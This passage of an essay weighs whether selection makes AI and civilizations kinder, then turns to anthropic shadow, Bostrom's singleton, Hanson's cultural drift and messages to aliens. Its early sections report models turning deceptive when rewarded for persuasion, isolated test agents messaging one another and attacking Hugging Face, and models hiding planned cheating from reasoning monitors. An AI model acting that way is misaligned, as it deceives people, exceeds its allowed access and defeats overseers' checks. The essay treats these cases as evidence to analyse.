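This happened even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. The models were small and other language models played the audiences, so the percentages may not carry over to real customers and voters. But the experiment shows a gap in the domestication argument. The audiences were breeders in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because the models that pleased them won. They chose the messages that persuaded them, and this also selected for dishonesty because it was persuasive, without any model needing a desire to survive.

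Groups of agents can also develop traits that tests of a single agent would miss. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name for something. Populations settled on one name without a leader, and often favoured particular names even when individual agents had no preference at the start. A population might settle on a harmful custom in the same way.

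### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. An investigation published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

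The agents coordinated well, but their coordination harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Judged only by how its members worked together, the collective would look impressively cooperative. The incident happened within one evaluation, not over many generations, so it doesn't show that natural selection had made the agents selfish. But it weakens Boudry's suggestion that language models that appear to deceive are largely continuing a story, because the company they broke into was real.

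Boudry could reply that developers will now train this behaviour out of their models, as they have with other faults. They may succeed, but they have to choose their method carefully. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized models when their written reasoning revealed that they planned to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A developer who checked only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

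### People and machines as one unit

People and AI might also become a single collective that selection acts on as a whole. The biologist Paul Rainey compares this to the merger of microbes that produced complex cells. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the main requirement is for children to inherit the features of their parents' partnership with AI that affected how well the parents did. For example, parents who relied on an AI assistant for medical advice could copy its software to their child's device. If some families' assistants kept them healthier and helped them have more children, those families and their assistants would become more common.

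The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, which describes later work by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, calls the idea speculative. The idea also depends on a close link between a person's descendants and the AI's. Mitochondria have such a link with their hosts, but a company can copy one assistant to millions of people and keep selling it after any one family has died out. Selection would then favour whatever makes the assistant sell, which might be medical advice or flattery.

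Companies that combine employees and AI agents are a more realistic example for the near future. They can fail, grow and copy one another within a few years, much faster than families can. Selection among them should favour people and agents who work well together, at least where this affects profits. It would put less pressure on companies to treat outsiders well. An insurer whose AI wrongly rejects claims from people too ill to appeal might outcompete one that pays those claims, unless courts, regulators or angry customers make the rejections expensive.

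### Whether postbiological networks would be more ethical

Smart could be right that machines will treat people better than people treat one another. Boudry notes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed an animal's instinct to save itself, which is why cattle still kick when in distress. Developers can try to build systems that never had this instinct. An AI tutor doesn't get tired or need to feed its own children, so it could be more patient with a slow student than most human teachers. If developers want such systems and can tell when they have them, copying could quickly spread them across the world.

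But this would be the result of people's values and their skill at checking, not of survival. Smart also expects the ethics to last after postbiological life succeeds us, when humans would no longer be doing the breeding. Lo and Zhao calculate what happens after human control ends if people then repair helpful and self-directed systems equally often. Suppose shocks are rare and helping reduces growth by only 5% per cycle. After 50 cycles, about one human generation, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to one that never does, falls to about 8% of its starting value. Selection would reverse the domestication even if no system rebelled.

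Machines might still have good reasons to cooperate with one another. They could interact repeatedly, keep perfect records of cheating and punish it quickly, so the conditions for reciprocity and reputation could be easier to satisfy than among any group of people. Such a network might be far more orderly than human society. But as in human society, reciprocity and reputation wouldn't protect outsiders with nothing to offer, who by then could include humans. Smart needs another reason to think the machines would care about them.

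Singer argues that reasoning leads people to extend moral concern beyond their own group, and the same could happen with machines. Since machines didn't evolve in small bands, they may have fewer tribal instincts to overcome. But Singer's argument relies on having to justify oneself to others, and agents that coordinate among themselves may never have to justify anything to an outsider.

Researchers could start testing Smart's expectation now by giving successive generations of agents tasks in which the easiest solution harms someone who isn't a customer, can't complain and would never find out. If newer agents avoided the harm more often, even when they had no sign that anyone was checking, that would support him. If they avoided it only when they detected a test, people would have selected them for passing tests.

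## What happens when only one collective is left

Selection between collectives needs many of them, whether their members are people or machines. But the number of independent societies has been falling for thousands of years. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC. It now has about 200 states, which share germs, markets and software.

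As societies merge, there are fewer variants to compare and fewer failed societies for successful ones to replace. Once only one society exists, the between-group term in the Price equation is zero. The society can then change only from within, as some members or customs outdo others or people decide to do things differently.

### A world without spares

Suppose 100 societies each have a 10% chance of failing in any century, and their failures are independent. The chance that all of them fail in the same century is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A single world society might be ten times as safe as any one of them, with a 1% chance of failing per century. The table gives the chance that at least one society is left.

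| Centuries elapsed | 100 societies, failures never replaced | 100 societies, failures replaced every century | One world society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 50 | 40% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 37% |

Having many societies helps for a while, but in the long run it matters more whether survivors resettle the land of societies that failed. If they keep doing so, the population can last almost indefinitely. Otherwise, even 100 societies will probably all be gone within 50 centuries.

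Replacement doesn't help against a disaster that hits every society at once. If the 100 societies also face a 1% chance per century of a shock that destroys them all, their chance of lasting 100 centuries drops to 37%, the same as for the single world. Such shocks are more likely when societies are connected and alike. Andean farmers traditionally grow many kinds of potato, so one disease rarely ruins the whole crop. The Irish poor of the 1840s depended heavily on one kind, and about a million people died after blight destroyed the crop.

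A united world might fight fewer wars and could send food wherever harvests fail. But to have a 90% chance of lasting 100 centuries, it would have to reduce its risk of collapse to about 0.1% per century. With no other worlds to observe, it could learn how to do this only from disasters small enough to survive.

### What a long record of survival is worth

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) warn in *Anthropic Shadow* that humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is biased evidence that we are safe. Observers cannot find a disaster in their planet's past that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to look. The histories that observers cannot see lie in what the paper calls the anthropic shadow.

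For example, suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Intelligent life would then survive on the roughly 500 planets without an eruption and on about 50 of those with one. If geologists on these 550 planets pooled their records, they would find eruptions on only 50, or 9%, and would underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. If nobody ever survived an eruption, they would find none, however common eruptions were.

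Ćirković and colleagues think this affects estimates of the risk from asteroids, giant volcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares, to the extent that they rely on traces on Earth. It should matter less where there is independent evidence, such as telescope counts of nearby asteroids.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the factor of 5.5 is based on only half of the evidence. Survivors should expect their past to contain unusually few eruptions, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel out.

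Running the volcano example for ten periods instead of one illustrates this. Suppose 10,000 dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption per period, and 10,000 safer planets each have a 1 in 11 chance. After ten periods, life remains on only about 25 of the dangerous planets but on about 4,260 of the safer ones. Of these, about 10 dangerous planets and 385 safer ones have had exactly one eruption. A geologist who finds exactly one eruption in her planet's record therefore almost certainly lives on a safer planet, and the frequency she observed is a good guide to the real risk.

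This reasoning is harder to apply if the risk is the same everywhere, as it would be if it followed from a law of physics. In a large enough universe, a few planets would survive by luck even if disasters were common, and their inhabitants would also see a long history of survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, therefore looked for evidence other than survival. If disasters often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers should live on planets that formed early. Because Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, they inferred with 95% confidence that such disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average.

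Thomas thinks people can use their own survival as evidence even in this case. He imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She could take Earth's long history as evidence that the risk is low, and an Earthling who knows the same facts has no good reason to disagree with her. But he admits that his answer relies on contested principles about how to reason from one's own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a blog post that also rejects the effect, calls its conclusion extremely uncertain.

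Thomas has the better argument about natural risks that vary from planet to planet. If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, humans would have had only about a 2 in a billion chance of lasting this long. But we can learn very little about new risks from the record. People have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years. The chance of getting through those years without a war that destroys civilization would be about 92% if the risk were 10% per century and about 99% if it were 1%, so surviving this long is hardly evidence for one over the other. The same is true of the risks of a world society connected closely enough to fail as a unit, because such a society is about as new as nuclear weapons.

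### Bostrom and the danger of competition

Even if civilization lasts, it may lose what makes it worth preserving. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) criticizes the "Panglossian" view that because evolution has led to minds, knowledge and better lives, we can trust it to continue in a good direction. Bostrom accepts that there has been progress, but argues that it may have been luck. Even if it wasn't, the conditions that made worthwhile lives useful for survival may be temporary.

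He describes two ways this could go wrong. In one, people copy their minds into computers, and the copies compete for work. Some save effort by hiring specialized programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing and finally their decisions. Copies that keep doing these things themselves gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and extremely intelligent economy in which nobody is conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, because jokes, music and friendship no longer help anyone to multiply.

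One reason to hope otherwise is that animals often evolve extravagant displays. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and human art and humour may likewise have evolved partly to impress others. Bostrom doubts that such displays would last, since there may be more efficient ways to prove one's qualities, just as banks already prefer to see a borrower's accounts rather than an expensive watch.

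A single country couldn't easily opt out of this competition. Suppose it spends part of its income on worthwhile but unproductive activities and grows by 2% a year, while an equally rich rival grows by 3%. Its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 27% after one century and to less than 1% after five centuries. It may still be far richer than it was, but its rival will control nearly all of that wealth and could take the rest.

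Bostrom concludes that if competition leads this way, only a "singleton" could prevent it, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. Because it would have no rivals, it could tax mindless work and subsidize lives worth living. He doesn't think a free market would do this well enough, because everyone might want such lives to continue but leave others to pay for them. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* quotes him as thinking it "more likely true than not" that a singleton will eventually form.

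Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), explains how rivals make that harder. A totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders trains loyal successors. To keep up with freer countries, it has to let some of those successors see how people live elsewhere, which can weaken their loyalty. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, studied in New York as a young Soviet official and later spent ten years as ambassador to Canada before helping design Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. A world government would have no foreign countries for its officials to visit. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't leave it.

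Selection would also continue inside a collective that had no outside rivals. Officials would still compete for promotion and companies for contracts, and a singleton that rewarded the wrong things could produce the joyless world it was meant to prevent. Bostrom says a singleton would therefore have to change which kinds of people and machines do well within it. But that requires rulers who know what is worth protecting and keep caring about it, and no outside competitor would correct them if they didn't.

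### Hanson and the danger of drift

In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, the economist Robin Hanson (2024) worries that selection has become too weak. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks that evolution between species does more to keep life well adapted than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. There used to be hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war or famine could destroy one with bad customs. They have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then, at least among elites, into something close to a single world culture.

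Wealth, health and peace now keep nearly every culture alive, so there is little left to eliminate harmful customs. People are also changing their customs very quickly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that by the time people are old, even the deepest values around them seem to have changed. He thinks reason explains little of this change.

His main evidence is the fall in birth rates. In the 1950s women had about five children on average, and they now have a little over two. In South Korea the average is below one. If women everywhere had 1.4 children, each generation would be about a third smaller than the last.

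"Drift" may be the wrong word for this. Biologists use it for random change, but birth rates have fallen in almost every country, probably because of shared causes such as contraception, girls' education and the survival of more children. A custom can also be maladaptive without being bad. A woman who has two children and a career may be better off than her grandmother, who had no choice about having eight children.

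In his blog essay *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that "maladaptive lineages go away", so people who want their values to last should make sure they are adaptive. This is true if people mostly get their values from their parents. But a culture with few children can still last by converting other people's children, as cities have done for centuries by attracting migrants from the countryside.

Selection through birth rates could still be powerful. The Amish, a conservative Christian group, have about 400,000 members in North America and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be 13 billion of them in 300 years. Hanson compares groups that grow this fast to the early Christians, who took over the Roman Empire in about three centuries. But he expects such a group would create a rich, peaceful world culture, which would then drift as ours has.

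The example fits Smart's claim poorly. The Amish would owe their success to large families and to keeping most of their children in the community. They usually end formal schooling at about 14, and as pacifists they rely on other people's armies. They may be admirable in other ways, but selection wouldn't be favouring them for being more intelligent or better protected.

### Stewart and deliberate evolution

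Stewart thinks foresight can do for a single global organization what competition did for smaller ones. Without foresight, in his view, evolution is guided only by the past. He cites Karl Popper's remark that thinking "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". An engineer can reject a bad bridge design before the bridge is built, and humanity could similarly work out which ways of organizing the planet would fail and avoid them.

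But engineers trust their calculations because they have tested them on many bridges, including some that fell down. There are no failed world societies to test a theory against. Stewart would have to rely on the pattern he sees in the history of life, in which small units repeatedly join into larger ones. Even if he is right about that pattern, a world government couldn't use it to work out how much power to give its courts or police.

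He also says slavery could end only once enough people had developed the reasoning needed to imagine a slave's life, and that steering evolution will take an even more advanced kind of thinking, which few people are capable of yet. But most Britons already disapproved of slavery decades before they campaigned against it. Better understanding would probably help, but it may not make people act.

### How the three views bear on one another

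Bostrom noticed the fall in birth rates twenty years before Hanson wrote about maladaptive culture. He pointed out that people who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but hardly anyone wants that. He calls this an "evolutionary disequilibrium" and thinks it is one reason incomes have grown faster than population. Bostrom is therefore afraid of what may happen when selection ends the disequilibrium, while Hanson fears what will happen if our culture stays maladaptive.

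Hanson would like selection to be strong enough to discipline cultures again, but that could bring back the competition that Bostrom thinks may destroy everything valuable. Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, would complete the merger that Hanson thinks is already leading culture astray. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) criticized Bostrom's later suggestion that the world might need much stronger policing and global governance if small groups could easily build weapons of mass destruction. He doubted that technology was heading that way and warned against relying too much on governance.

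The two fears may apply at different times. Weak selection could let harmful customs spread for a century or two, until groups that multiply faster replace the people who follow them. If minds in computers could copy themselves in minutes, that replacement might take weeks. Hanson's problem looks more urgent for human families, and Bostrom's for machines or copied minds.

Stewart wants to avoid both dangers by deliberate choice, but his goal is to survive future selection, which is different from protecting what people value now. He hopes people will learn to find satisfaction in whatever future evolution requires of them. He would advise the workers in Bostrom's world of endless drudgery to learn to enjoy it. That might make them happier, but Bostrom would say that they had still lost music, play and friendship. Stewart answers the objection that facts alone can't tell us what to value by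 saying that nearly everyone already wants humanity to continue. That is true, but most people also care about what kind of life continues.

If Hanson's doubt about reason were completely right, it would undermine Stewart's plan, because people could hardly steer their evolution if argument didn't affect their customs. The abolition of slavery suggests that argument has some effect, at least when campaigners and rebels pressure those in power. But Hanson is right that people in a world with one culture would have trouble noticing their mistakes.

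The most promising compromise is to unite against a few shared dangers and leave most other things to independent societies. Governments could jointly track asteroids and control nuclear weapons while countries tried different schools, taxes and family policies, which others could copy or avoid. Bostrom allows for something like this when he says that a singleton could be minimal and tolerate experiments. People would still need to agree on which dangers to handle together, and a government strong enough to control everyone's nuclear weapons might not remain minimal.

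### Whether lasting civilizations would be kind

Zaitsev sent greetings toward other stars because he expected any recipients to be kinder than humans. He sent one in 2008 toward Gliese 581, a star about 20 light years away, and it should arrive in 2029. Smart supports Brin's call for experts from many fields and countries to debate sending such messages before anyone sends more.

Suppose most young civilizations destroy themselves and a few last for a million years. The survivors must have avoided nuclear war or something like it. That might take restraint among their members, or a government harsh enough to keep order, but neither requires kindness to outsiders. Until a civilization meets another, how it would treat outsiders doesn't affect its survival, so selection can't act on that trait.

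Once civilizations meet, selection could favour several kinds of behaviour. Cautious civilizations might last because nobody finds them. Ruthless ones might last because they destroy possible rivals while those rivals are still weak. Cooperative ones might gain knowledge and allies, as Stewart expects. The Dutch East India Company attacked the weak Banda Islands but traded peacefully with Japan, which was too strong to conquer. A civilization a million years ahead of us would almost certainly win a war, and we might have little to offer it in peace except curiosities. Our best protection might be the enormous resources needed to cross space, but self-copying probes could reduce those to very little.

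Stewart is more hopeful. He thinks a planet has to unite by its own efforts, just as a chick has to develop without anyone reaching into the egg. Civilizations that had already united would know this and leave us alone until we had too. That would explain why we haven't heard from anyone, but the same would be true if everyone were hiding, if nobody were there, or if someone were deciding what to do about us.

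Even if most lasting civilizations were kind, our neighbours might not be typical. Suppose 99 civilizations each stay in one star system and another expands to 1,000. The expanding civilization then holds about 91% of inhabited systems, so a message to a random inhabited system will probably reach it. An expanding civilization need not be cruel. Bostrom suggests that a well-run singleton might wait to settle space until it could make sure its colonies would keep its basic laws, but a civilization that didn't wait would get to most places first.

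Smart's own theory makes the problem worse. If the most advanced and ethical civilizations withdraw into something like black holes, the ones still living around ordinary stars, where Zaitsev aimed his messages, may not yet be as good. The commenter Alex thought nobody would be listening and compared sending messages to prayer.

Nobody can call back a radio message, and a mistake by one sender could affect everyone on Earth. Suppose ten groups have powerful transmitters, sending is in fact dangerous, and each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one sends a message is about 65%. A debate like the one Brin wanted could prevent the most optimistic group from deciding for everybody else, though it couldn't tell us what aliens are like.
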